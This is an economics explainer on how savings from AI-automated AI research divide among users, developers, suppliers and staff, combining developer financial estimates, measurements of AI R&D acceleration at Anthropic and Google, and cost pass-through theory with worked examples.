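# Who gains when AI makes AI cheaper to produce

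## What gets cheaper and who can receive the saving

AI developers are companies that train AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google. Building a model takes a lot of research and engineering, such as designing experiments, writing the code that runs on the chips, and finding ways to get the same answer with less computation. AI systems now do a growing part of that work, and "automated AI research" means that they do most of it. One result is cheaper AI. Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had helped make its own infrastructure cheaper to run, and that OpenAI promised to pass the saving on to its customers.

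Sellers do not always cut their prices when their costs fall, and economists have long studied when they do. Applying that work to AI requires defining some terms, because "cost", "margin" and "profit" each have several meanings in this business. People who disagree about who gains are often using different meanings.

### How a developer earns and spends money

An AI developer pays for experiments, failed attempts, the final training run and staff before it makes its first sale. This research spending is a fixed cost because it stays the same however many customers the model attracts. Once the model is on sale, every request occupies chips and uses electricity. This serving cost, which the industry calls inference, rises with use, so it is a marginal cost. Both kinds of spending go largely on compute, meaning computing power, counted in chips or chip-hours. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition,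 and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) also models AI as having a high up-front investment and a low marginal cost of use.

The income comes mostly from subscriptions and token sales. A token is a small piece of text or data that a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Business customers usually pay per million tokens, at a higher rate for those the model writes than for those it reads. Developers also sell several versions of a product, or tiers, at very different prices. In September 2026, OpenAI's mid-range GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, while its economy model, GPT-6 Luna, cost 10 cents and 50 cents (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

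The research institute Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 finances from press reports of the company's own late-year projections, so the figures are approximate. Revenue was about $4.5 billion and expenses were $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to compute for research and training, $2.7 billion to serving, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Anthropic was still clearly spending more on building models than on running them. A 10% saving on research and training compute would have been worth $410 million, compared with $270 million for a 10% saving on serving.

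### An example in dollars per million tokens

If a developer charges $10 per million tokens, which is Sol's rate for written tokens, and serving them costs $6 (an invented figure), the developer keeps $4. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is 40%.

Now automated research lowers the cost of serving the same tokens to $4, which leaves a saving of $2 to divide. The pass-through rate is the fall in price divided by the fall in marginal cost, so at a rate of 1, prices fall by the whole saving.

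| New price | Pass-through rate | Developer keeps, per million tokens | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | $6 | 60% |
| $9 | 0.5 | $5 | 56% |
| $8 | 1 | $4 | 50% |

In the last row, buyers received all of the saving, but the gross margin still rose from 40% to 50% because the same $4 of gross profit is a larger share of a lower price. So a rising gross margin does not by itself prove that a developer kept the saving. To tell, you also need to know the price.

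Buyers gain consumer surplus, which is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. A law firm that would pay up to $30 for a million tokens has a surplus of $20 at a price of $10 and $21 at a price of $9. A customer who would pay at most $9.50 doesn't buy at $10, but buys at $9 and gains 50 cents. How much more customers buy after a price cut depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in quantity when price falls by one percent. If it is above 1, customers spend more in total after the cut than before, so a company whose AI bill has doubled may well be paying less per token. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) forecasts a similar pattern, in which the costs of AI keep falling while customers' total spending has to keep rising if the developers are to become profitable.

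A model can improve while its price stays the same, so analysts try to track the quality-adjusted price, which is the price of a fixed level of performance from whichever model delivers it. Sol and Luna beat their predecessors on benchmarks at half the price or less, so the quality-adjusted price fell by more than list prices did.

List prices can also be far from what people pay. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 listed at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, but Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) report in *AI Value Capture* an average of 99 cents per million tokens on their own long, multi-step tasks. The model read about 300 tokens for each one it wrote, and more than 90% of what it read was text the system had already stored, which cost 50 cents per million. The effective price is this average, after discounts and the buyer's choice of models.

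If the saving is in research, the $6 does not change, so the pass-through rate has a denominator of zero and is undefined. Users can still gain from cheaper research, through better models or through new rivals that can now afford to enter, but both routes are slower and harder to trace than a price cut.

### Where a dollar of saving can go

| Destination | Who receives it | Where it would show |
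|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Buyers | Effective prices |
| Better models at the same price | Buyers, and people who use free versions | Quality-adjusted prices, usage limits |
| Profit | Shareholders | Operating income, cash in the bank |
| More compute | The developer's future models, or its capacity to serve | Chips and chip-hours bought |
| Higher payments to suppliers | Makers and owners of chips, memory, data centres and power plants | The price of a chip-hour |
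| Higher pay | Staff | Salaries and stock awards |

Free users cannot receive a price cut, so they can benefit from cheaper serving only through a better model or a higher usage limit. They are a large group. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI spent 40% to 50% of its serving compute in 2025 on free users. Staff can also receive some of the saving, though a smaller share. OpenAI awarded its employees about $6 billion in stock that year, according to the same paper.

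A developer's compute bill can rise because it buys more compute or because suppliers charge more, and the two are easy to confuse in its accounts. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed this mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation scheme and $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year terms. Part of that $5.0 billion bought extra capacity and the rest was a premium to suppliers with spare chips, but the total doesn't show how much went to each. Economists call such a premium a scarcity rent, which is income a supplier earns because nobody can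 quickly expand the supply of what it sells.

Such payments can be large. Close to half of OpenAI's reported $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to one supplier, Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### Why "reinvested" does not answer the question

If the price in the example stays at $10, the developer has $2 more per million tokens than before. It can give the $2 to shareholders or buy chips for the next training run, and the buyer pays $10 in both cases. Developers and their defenders often say that savings are reinvested, which may be true, but reinvestment is something a developer does with its margin after buyers have paid it.

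Who gains depends first on whether the quality-adjusted price falls, and then on how the developer spends any part of the saving it keeps as margin.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a hypothetical example that separates a model's margin from its developer's annual profit. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, a gross margin of 75%, so it makes $2 billion over its life, after training costs. In that same year the company spends $10 billion training the successor and loses $7 billion overall. It loses money despite the high margin because it spends that margin, and more, on the next model.

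A real company's accounts look less healthy than Amodei's toy example. Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI's for the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model. Revenue was about $6 billion and serving cost $4 billion, which leaves a gross margin of roughly 30%. Staff, marketing and administration took nearly all of the rest. OpenAI had spent some $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, so on this estimate GPT-5 did not earn back its development cost before a successor replaced it. Sevilla and colleagues concede that the comparison is rough, because there is no clean way to assign research spending to a particular model and work on GPT-5 probably helped later ones too.

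Two things complicate the scheme. First, margin that a developer spends on research this year can come back to users next year as a better model, so the second stage feeds the first stage of the following round. Second, suppliers can take a share before the developer sets any price. Suppose that the whole $6 of serving cost is chip rental, and new software halves the chip-hours needed. At unchanged rental prices, the cost would fall to $3. But Nishball and colleagues found that the price of one-year rental contracts for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, had risen 40% from its low point in October 2025. If rental prices rose that much, the cost would fall only to $4.20, and the chips' owner would get $1.20 of the $3 saving. An analyst who compares prices with serving costs will miss this unless efficiency is also measured in chip-hours.

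### Four rival answers

Users gain most. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that a business can switch AI providers by changing a setting, so competition turns most of the new value into consumer surplus. They add that open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge, because any company can run and sell a model whose parameters are published. For example, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens, against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and found that prices had fallen as performance improved.

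Developers can keep the saving as higher margins. Nishball and colleagues at the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on serving had risen from 38% to over 70% within the year as tokens became cheaper to produce. They expect such margins to last because no developer has enough compute to serve the whole market. Amodei takes a milder view, that three or four firms with somewhat different models will settle at margins that are "not astronomical" but above zero. Athey and Scott Morton show in theory how a supplier with market power can "blunt pass-through" of productivity gains.

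Developers spend the saving on competing with each other. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also argue that developers have to put every dollar into the next training run, because those who stop to take profits fall behind. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

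Suppliers can take the saving. The consultancy BCG names chip designers, memory and equipment makers, and the owners of scarce electric power as the biggest winners of the boom so far. Garicano and Saa-Requejo see rents going to Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and three memory makers, though Nishball and colleagues object that Nvidia and TSMC have hardly raised their prices.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo appear under three of the four headings without contradicting themselves. "Users gain most" and "developers keep it" are conflicting answers about the first stage, while "the race absorbs it" is an answer about the second. Suppliers can gain at either stage, through higher prices for chip-hours before the developer sets its price or through the developer's spending of its margin afterwards. The shares still have to add up, so if users receive nearly all of a saving, little is left for the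 race to absorb. A developer with large future bills has a reason to resist passing on that much. Anthropic's signed compute and infrastructure commitments came to about $895 billion by the time of its November filing. Before that total was public, Williams (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company's annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover its commitments.

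### The order of an assessment

1. Establish which cost fell, research or serving, and by how much.
2. Work out how much of such a fall a seller would pass on in theory.
3. Judge how competitive the market is, including the imitation lag, which is the time until rivals match a leader's model or efficiency gain.
4. Check the prediction against what buyers pay, in effective and quality-adjusted prices.
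5. Read the developers' accounts for the margin that remains and for what they spent it on.
6. Look at the prices of chips, memory and power for the suppliers' share.
7. Compare the result with semiconductors, where costs fell quickly for decades.
8. Do the same with cloud computing, where a few large firms sell compute.
9. Ask which users the saving reaches, by tier, by country and by whether they pay at all.
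10. Try the whole procedure on one case, OpenAI's price cuts of July 2026, before judging how widely the gains are likely to spread.

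## Which costs automated research cuts

Automated research can make a model cheaper to run, make the next model cheaper to develop, or make a model better at the same cost. These changes affect users in different ways and after different delays, so an analyst has to know which of them happened to work out who gains.

Serving costs fall when the same answer takes less chip time. A language model mostly repeats a few mathematical operations, and engineers write small programs, called kernels, to run each operation efficiently on a particular chip. A better kernel might, for example, move less data in and out of memory. Suppose that one operation takes up half of the chip time behind a request, and an AI system writes a kernel that runs it twice as fast. The request now needs 25% less chip time, and the cost of serving a million tokens in the earlier example falls from $6 to $4.50. The developer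 saves that money on every request from the day it installs the kernel, so it could cut its price the same week. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, rewrote some of its own serving code. Training runs use kernels too, so the same kernel can also lower research costs.

Research costs fall when a developer needs fewer attempts to find something that works. If an experiment costs $1 million and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $10 million. An AI system that chose experiments well enough for one in five to succeed would halve that, though customers would notice nothing at first. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of this sort of judgment, in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Better choices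 should mean fewer wasted runs, but these percentages don't show how many runs or how much money would be saved.

Quality can rise when a developer trains a small model to reproduce a large model's answers to many questions, a method called distillation. The small model does less computation for each token, so it is cheaper to serve. If it is nearly as good as the large one, customers of the economy tier get something close to the flagship at the economy price. Customers of the more expensive tiers can also gain by switching, and neither gain would appear in list prices. At OpenAI's September 2026 prices, a customer who became able to use the economy model for a task instead of the mid-range one would save 95% on written tokens without any price cut.

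Developers sometimes improve a model without changing its price. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, about three weeks after 3.7 Flash, and presented it as better at reasoning and coding "at the same speed and low cost of 3.7", according to Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*. Buyers paid nothing extra for the improvement, regardless of what Google spent to make it.

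### What free labour would be worth

The size of a saving depends on the size of the original cost. Epoch AI compared its estimate for Anthropic with the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed figures when they went public in January 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
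| Research and training compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Serving compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including "other" | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (in the row above) | 27% | 15% |

Anthropic could have saved at most 30% of its 2025 spending by paying its researchers nothing. The true limit was lower, because that 30% also includes other employees' pay and costs such as marketing and office rent. MiniMax's accounts list staff costs separately, and its entire payroll was 15% of spending. AI systems that replace researchers also add to compute costs.

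The Anthropic column is the least reliable of the three, because Epoch AI had to infer it from a projected loss of $5.2 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%. It is also out of date. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost as much between July and September 2026 as everything it bought in 2025, so labour is now a smaller share of costs than the table shows, unless pay has grown just as fast.

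Compute made up the other 70% of Anthropic's spending in 2025, and better algorithms can reduce that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic has sometimes used the term "compute multiplier" for an improvement that gets more capability out of the same chips. A multiplier of 2 in research and training would have let Anthropic do the same work for $2.05 billion less, or 21% of its total spending. The same multiplier in serving would have saved another $1.35 billion, or 14%. Together these savings would have exceeded the company's entire staff costs, and a second doubling of efficiency in both areas would have raised them to 53% of total spending.

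If automated research makes AI much cheaper, it will be mostly because AI systems find better algorithms, and only to a small extent because they cost less than people. The number of jobs or tasks that AI has taken over is therefore a poor guide to the saving.

### How much of the research AI systems do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing its code, which is where AI systems have made some of their clearest gains. Benchmarks also mostly test software engineering, and are much less informative about whether an AI system can choose a good idea. Among other measures, Chan and colleagues want companies to track how their research spending divides between capital, such as compute, and labour. The best-known evidence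 on automation from 2026 does not measure this split.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's model-development work AI does, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and grouped them under 542 headings of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how people carried out these tasks and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model graded each task on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

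By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and was not fully autonomous in any of it.

A Claude model that grades Claude's contribution may overstate it. If it overstated both months equally, the steep rise is more believable than the 26% figure. But even an accurate grade would measure only Claude's share of the work, and a quarter of the work may not account for a quarter of the cost. Tidying up a chart and launching a large training run both count as tasks, but the training run can use millions of dollars' worth of chips whether a person or Claude starts it.

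METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the speed of AI research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

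The published evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

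METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

A doubling of pace doesn't prove automation by itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on the public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived at roughly the same time. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same time as that speedup, so Anthropic seems to have doubled a pace that was already fast.

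The 2024 jump also shows that progress doesn't necessarily lower costs. Scores rose faster because reasoning models write more tokens per answer, but many answers therefore took more computing to produce. METR's estimate doesn't measure cost either, since a benchmark score doesn't account for what the developer paid to reach it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have given some idea of where the spending goes, but Anthropic dropped that part midway.

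Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It added that some components were becoming automated but that humans remained involved. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve those systems' successors.

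Both statements could be true. AI could speed up several steps while the slowest step still determines how long it takes to get from first idea to finished model. Or ideas may be getting harder to find, and AI help may have kept progress steady. The two statements also served different purposes, since the October report was assessing whether the model was dangerous and Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of product launches. The report assessed this particular question, so its finding probably deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, at least for the months before October. Neither statement includes a figure for what Google saved.

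### Why research at twice the speed does not halve the price

The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omits that METR's result was limited to well-specified tasks. A reader could easily go further and conclude that AI will soon cost half as much.

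Anthropic's 2025 figures show the problem with that step. If the company had halved every price and customers had used the same amount, its revenue would have been $2.25 billion, less than the $2.7 billion it spent running its models for customers. Faster research doesn't reduce that cost unless some of the research goes into making the models cheaper to run.

Research itself may not have become cheaper. Twice the progress for the same money would halve the cost of each improvement, but Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. If its spending on research compute grew at that rate while its index score rose twice as fast, each point on the index would have cost twice as much in compute as the year before.

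The doubling in METR's estimate also corresponds to very different numbers elsewhere in the research process. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, roughly calculated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. A model's overall capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If algorithms used to supply half of one unit of progress a year, they must now supply 1.5 units to double the total, which is three times as much as before. If they used to supply two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra arrives at a range of 2.5 to 3 and widens it to 2 to 3, because other things may have contributed to the speed-up.

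Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in a standard formula where output is proportional to the square root of each:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute doesn't also speed up, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to around ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra says all of this is very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

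Faster coding alone might not be enough. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, one reader considered a researcher who spends half their time on work other than coding. If each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work, and nobody can speed that work up, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output. Real research is probably more flexible, but the example is a reason not to measure progress by lines of code.

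Making models improve twice as fast may require researchers to work ten times as fast. Both numbers measure speed, not cost. If a tenfold gain in labour productivity had let Anthropic do the same work in 2025 with a tenth of the payroll, it would have saved at most 27% of its spending.

Prices can also halve without any speed-up in research. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a 50% discount, although the model's safety report found no significant acceleration in research. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put the cost of an average task in its tests at $1.99 with the discount and $3.98 without. The discount was a temporary promotion and did not change the cost of running the model.

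Doubling the pace of research into cheaper serving would halve the serving cost after a year, compared with what it would otherwise have been, only if better algorithms were already halving the cost of a fixed level of performance every year. A cost of $6 would then fall to $1.50 instead of $3. If the cost had been falling by only 20% a year, doubling the pace would bring it to $3.84 instead of $4.80, which is only 20% lower. An analyst therefore needs to know how fast serving costs were falling before, and whether the faster research went into lowering them. Even then, $1.50 is the developer's cost, and the customer's price depends on how much of the saving the developer passes on.

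## How much of a cost cut sellers pass on

A seller without rivals will usually cut its price when its costs fall, but it may not pass on the whole saving. It cuts the price because each sale now earns more and a lower price brings in more sales. Much of the theory comes from the study of taxes, because a tax of $1 per unit affects a seller's decisions the same way as a $1 rise in its costs. The same results apply in reverse to a cost cut.

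An example makes the results easier to compare. Suppose buyers use 10 trillion tokens a day, minus 1 trillion for every dollar in the price of a million tokens. They use 3 trillion at $7 and 4 trillion at $6. A margin of $1 per million tokens earns sellers $1 million on every trillion tokens. Serving a million tokens costs $4 at first, and automated research lowers that to $2.

### A single seller

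A monopolist would look for the price that earns the most.

| Price | Tokens sold per day | Daily profit at a cost of $4 | Daily profit at a cost of $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 2 trillion | $8 million | $12 million |
| $7 | 3 trillion | $9 million | $15 million |
| $6 | 4 trillion | $8 million | $16 million |
| $5 | 5 trillion | $5 million | $15 million |

The monopolist's most profitable price is $7 before the saving and $6 after it. The cost falls by $2 and the price by $1, so the pass-through rate is 0.5. The monopolist cuts its price by choice, because at the lower cost it earns $16 million a day by charging $6 and would earn $15 million by staying at $7.

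The general rule takes a little calculus. Let p be the price at which buyers take a quantity Q, p′ the slope of that demand curve, and p″ the rate at which the slope changes. Selling one more unit brings in its price but requires a slightly lower price on all the others, so revenue rises by p + Qp′, where p′ is negative. The monopolist expands until this extra revenue equals its marginal cost, c:

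p + Qp′ = c

When c changes, Q has to change to keep the two sides equal. Differentiating gives (2p′ + Qp″) × dQ/dc = 1. Multiplying dQ/dc by the slope p′ turns the change in quantity into a change in price:

dp/dc = p′ / (2p′ + Qp″) = 1 / (2 − σ), where σ = −Qp″ / p′

*A Note on the Effect of Cost Changes on Prices* (Bulow and Pfleiderer, 1983) made this result for constant marginal cost standard. In the example the demand curve is a straight line, so p″ and σ are both 0 and the rate is 1/2. The rate is the same for any straight line, however steep, so a monopolist facing one passes on half of a cost cut even if its customers are very price-sensitive.

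Percentages can make the same price cut look much smaller. The monopolist's cost fell by 50% and its price by only 14%, so it could seem to have kept nearly all of the saving. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, separates the pass-through rate, measured in money, from the "pass-through elasticity", which compares percentages. The elasticity is usually lower than the rate because the price is higher than the cost. An analyst who reads that a developer's costs halved while its prices fell by a seventh needs both amounts in dollars to work out how much of the saving the developer passed on.

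### The shape of demand

The curvature of demand, σ, is the percentage by which the demand curve flattens when the quantity sold rises by 1%. If σ is 0, each $1 price cut adds the same number of sales. If σ is positive, each further $1 cut adds more sales than the last, so a seller whose costs have fallen has a reason to cut its price further. If σ is negative, each further cut adds fewer sales, and the seller stops cutting sooner.

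Pass-through can be greater than 1. Suppose buyers instead use 128/p² trillion tokens a day, which is 2 trillion at $8 and 8 trillion at $4. The elasticity of demand is then 2 at every price, and a monopolist maximizes its profit by charging twice its cost. When its cost falls by $2, from $4 to $2, its price falls by $4, from $8 to $4. Its margin halves, but its sales quadruple, so its daily profit doubles from $8 million to $16 million. Here σ is 1.5, so pass-through is 1/(2 − 1.5) = 2.

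RBB Economics found that few studies have measured this curvature. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, think economists have been too pessimistic about estimating it, and suggest looking at why some buyers would pay more than others. σ tends to be high for niche products whose value varies greatly between customers, and low for products that save everyone about the same amount of money.

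Weyl and Fabinger also consider a product for which people would pay in proportion to their income. Their figures for the top of the income distribution imply a σ between about 1.3 and 1.7, so a monopolist would pass on 1.5 to 3 times its saving. Lower and middle incomes are less spread out, so it would pass on less there.

The value of tokens varies widely between customers in some uses and little in others. A law firm may value an answer at hundreds of times what a hobbyist would pay for it, while a tool that saves every office worker ten minutes is worth a similar amount to many customers. A developer's pass-through rate could therefore differ between its products even if it has the same rivals for all of them. If an analyst assumes straight-line demand, that assumption largely determines the pass-through rate they estimate.

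### More sellers

When there are several sellers, how much of a cost cut they pass on depends on how they compete. In the Cournot model, each firm decides how much to sell, taking the other firms' quantities as given. This is a reasonable first approximation for developers that have to commit to chips before they know exactly how many customers they will have.

Each of n equal firms sells Q/n, so a firm that sells one more unit loses revenue only on its own share of the market. Its condition is p + (Q/n)p′ = c. Multiplying by n and differentiating as before gives:

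dp/dc = n / (n + 1 − σ)

With one firm this becomes the monopoly formula, and as n grows it approaches 1. Under perfect competition, where no seller is large enough to influence the price, the price equals marginal cost and the whole saving reaches buyers. In the straight-line example, if every firm's cost falls from $4 to $2, the results are:

| Sellers | Price before | Price after | Pass-through rate | Buyers' daily gain | Sellers' daily gain | Buyers' share of the gain |
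|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7 | $6 | 0.50 | $3.5 million | $7.0 million | 33% |
| 2 | $6 | $4.67 | 0.67 | $6.2 million | $6.2 million | 50% |
| 5 | $5 | $3.33 | 0.83 | $9.7 million | $3.9 million | 71% |
| Perfect competition | $4 | $2 | 1.00 | $14.0 million | $0 | 100% |

The monopolist passes on half of the saving, but buyers receive only a third of the total gain. Serving the original 3 trillion tokens now costs $6 million less per day. Buyers get $3 million of that through the lower price, plus $0.5 million in benefit from a fourth trillion tokens that they didn't buy before. The monopolist keeps the other $3 million and earns $4 million on the fourth trillion. The extra sales mostly benefit the seller because the price is still far above cost.

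Weyl and Fabinger give the general relationship between the pass-through rate and each side's gain. For a small saving, a monopolist's profit rises by the full amount, because a small change from its best price makes almost no difference to profit. The buyers' gain comes on top, so the ratio of the buyers' gain to the monopolist's is the pass-through rate, here 0.5 to 1. Under perfect competition the two sides divide the saving between them, so a rate of 0.5 would mean equal gains. Working out the buyers' share therefore requires knowing how competitive the market is as well as the pass-through rate.

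AI models are not identical products, and customers who like one may not switch to another over a small difference in price. Weyl and Fabinger's formula covers this case as well, provided that the firms are similar to each other and their marginal costs are constant:

pass-through = 1 / (1 + θ(1 − σ))

θ measures market power. It is 1 for a monopoly, 1/n for n equal firms that each choose how much to sell, and 0 under perfect competition. For firms that sell different products and compete on price, θ is the share of customers lost after a price rise who leave the market instead of moving to a rival. If 80% of the customers a developer loses switch to other models, θ is 0.2. With straight-line demand, 83% of a cost cut is then passed on, the same as for five sellers of identical tokens. The formula treats θ as fixed, although it can change as prices fall.

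More competition can lower the pass-through rate. In the example with an elasticity of 2, a monopolist passes on twice its saving, two firms pass on 1.33 times the saving, and five firms pass on 1.11 times. Competition moves the rate towards 1, whether it starts above or below. Competition also lowers the price, so buyers are better off with five firms even though each further cost cut lowers the price by less. A large price cut is therefore weak evidence that a market is competitive.

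### A saving that only one developer has

The formulas so far apply when every seller's cost falls. A new kernel written by one developer's AI system lowers only that developer's cost until others find the same technique, so prices may fall much less at first.

With two quantity-setting firms, the price in the example is a third of the sum of 10 and the two firms' costs, so it starts at (10 + 4 + 4)/3, or $6. If only one firm's cost falls to $2, the price falls by 67 cents to $5.33, a pass-through rate of one third. If both costs fall to $2, the price falls to $4.67, a rate of two thirds. RBB Economics shows that, with n firms, a single firm's saving passes through at 1/n of the rate for a shared saving, so its rate is 1/(n + 1 − σ). In this model, the same saving per unit lowers the price equally whether the firm is large or small.

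The firm with the saving also gains sales, which rise from 2 trillion tokens a day to 3.33 trillion, while its rival's fall from 2 trillion to 1.33 trillion. Its profit rises from $4 million a day to $11.1 million, the rival's falls to $1.8 million, and buyers gain $2.9 million a day. Once the rival catches up, both firms earn $7.1 million a day and the buyers' gain rises to $6.2 million. Each day before the rival catches up therefore earns the first firm an extra $4 million, or about $360 million over three months.

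The result is more extreme if two firms sell identical products and compete on price alone, which economists call Bertrand competition. Both start with a price of $4, equal to their cost, and make no profit. When one firm's cost falls to $2, it can charge just under $4, take the whole market and earn almost $12 million a day. Buyers gain almost nothing until the rival can also produce for $2. Then the price falls to $2, and buyers receive the full cost saving. Fierce price competition can therefore leave the price almost unchanged throughout the imitation lag, which an observer could mistake for a lack of competition.

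A very large saving is an exception. If both firms' cost had been $8 and one firm's fell to $2, that firm would choose the monopoly price of $6, which is below its rival's cost. Buyers would immediately save $2 per million tokens. Economists call such an innovation "drastic". In the main example, even a fall in cost to zero would not be drastic, because the monopoly price would be $5 and the rival could still sell at $4.

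Results vary more when firms sell different products and compete on price. In a model with straight-line demand that RBB Economics describes, when only one firm's costs fall, it lowers its price by at least half of the saving, however many rivals it has. Its rivals lower their prices by less, and hardly at all if there are many firms. If one of many AI developers made such a saving, its customers would see a clear price cut, while other developers' customers would see almost none. Other common assumptions about demand lead to quite different rates, so there is no single predicted pass-through rate for one firm's saving in a market like this.

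Private savings also affect how hard developers look for more of them. The monopolist in the example earned $9 million a day before its cost fell and $16 million afterwards, a gain of $7 million a day. The same saving was worth almost $12 million a day to the firm in the price war, which had been earning no profit. Competition can thus strengthen the incentive to find savings, if the firm that finds one keeps its lead for a while. If rivals could copy every improvement on the first day, that firm would earn nothing extra and would have little reason to pay for the research.

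An improvement that every seller can use may still leave the price unchanged. Suppose an outside company invents the cheaper method and licenses it to a perfectly competitive industry for $2 per million tokens. Each seller pays $2 for serving and $2 for the licence, so the price stays at $4 and the inventor collects $12 million a day. If the method had been published and free to use, the price would have fallen to $2. An analyst should therefore ask what sellers pay to use an improvement, as well as whether they have access to it.

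### When capacity is short

Constant marginal cost is a convenient assumption, but serving more customers can become more expensive when chips are scarce. Ritz (2019), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, extends the formula to rising costs:

pass-through = 1 / (1 + (ε − θ)η + θ(1 − σ))

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, and η is the percentage by which marginal cost rises when a firm's output rises by 1%. With constant marginal cost, η is 0 and the extra term disappears. Buyers receive less of the saving when η is larger, because the extra sales that follow a price cut raise marginal cost.

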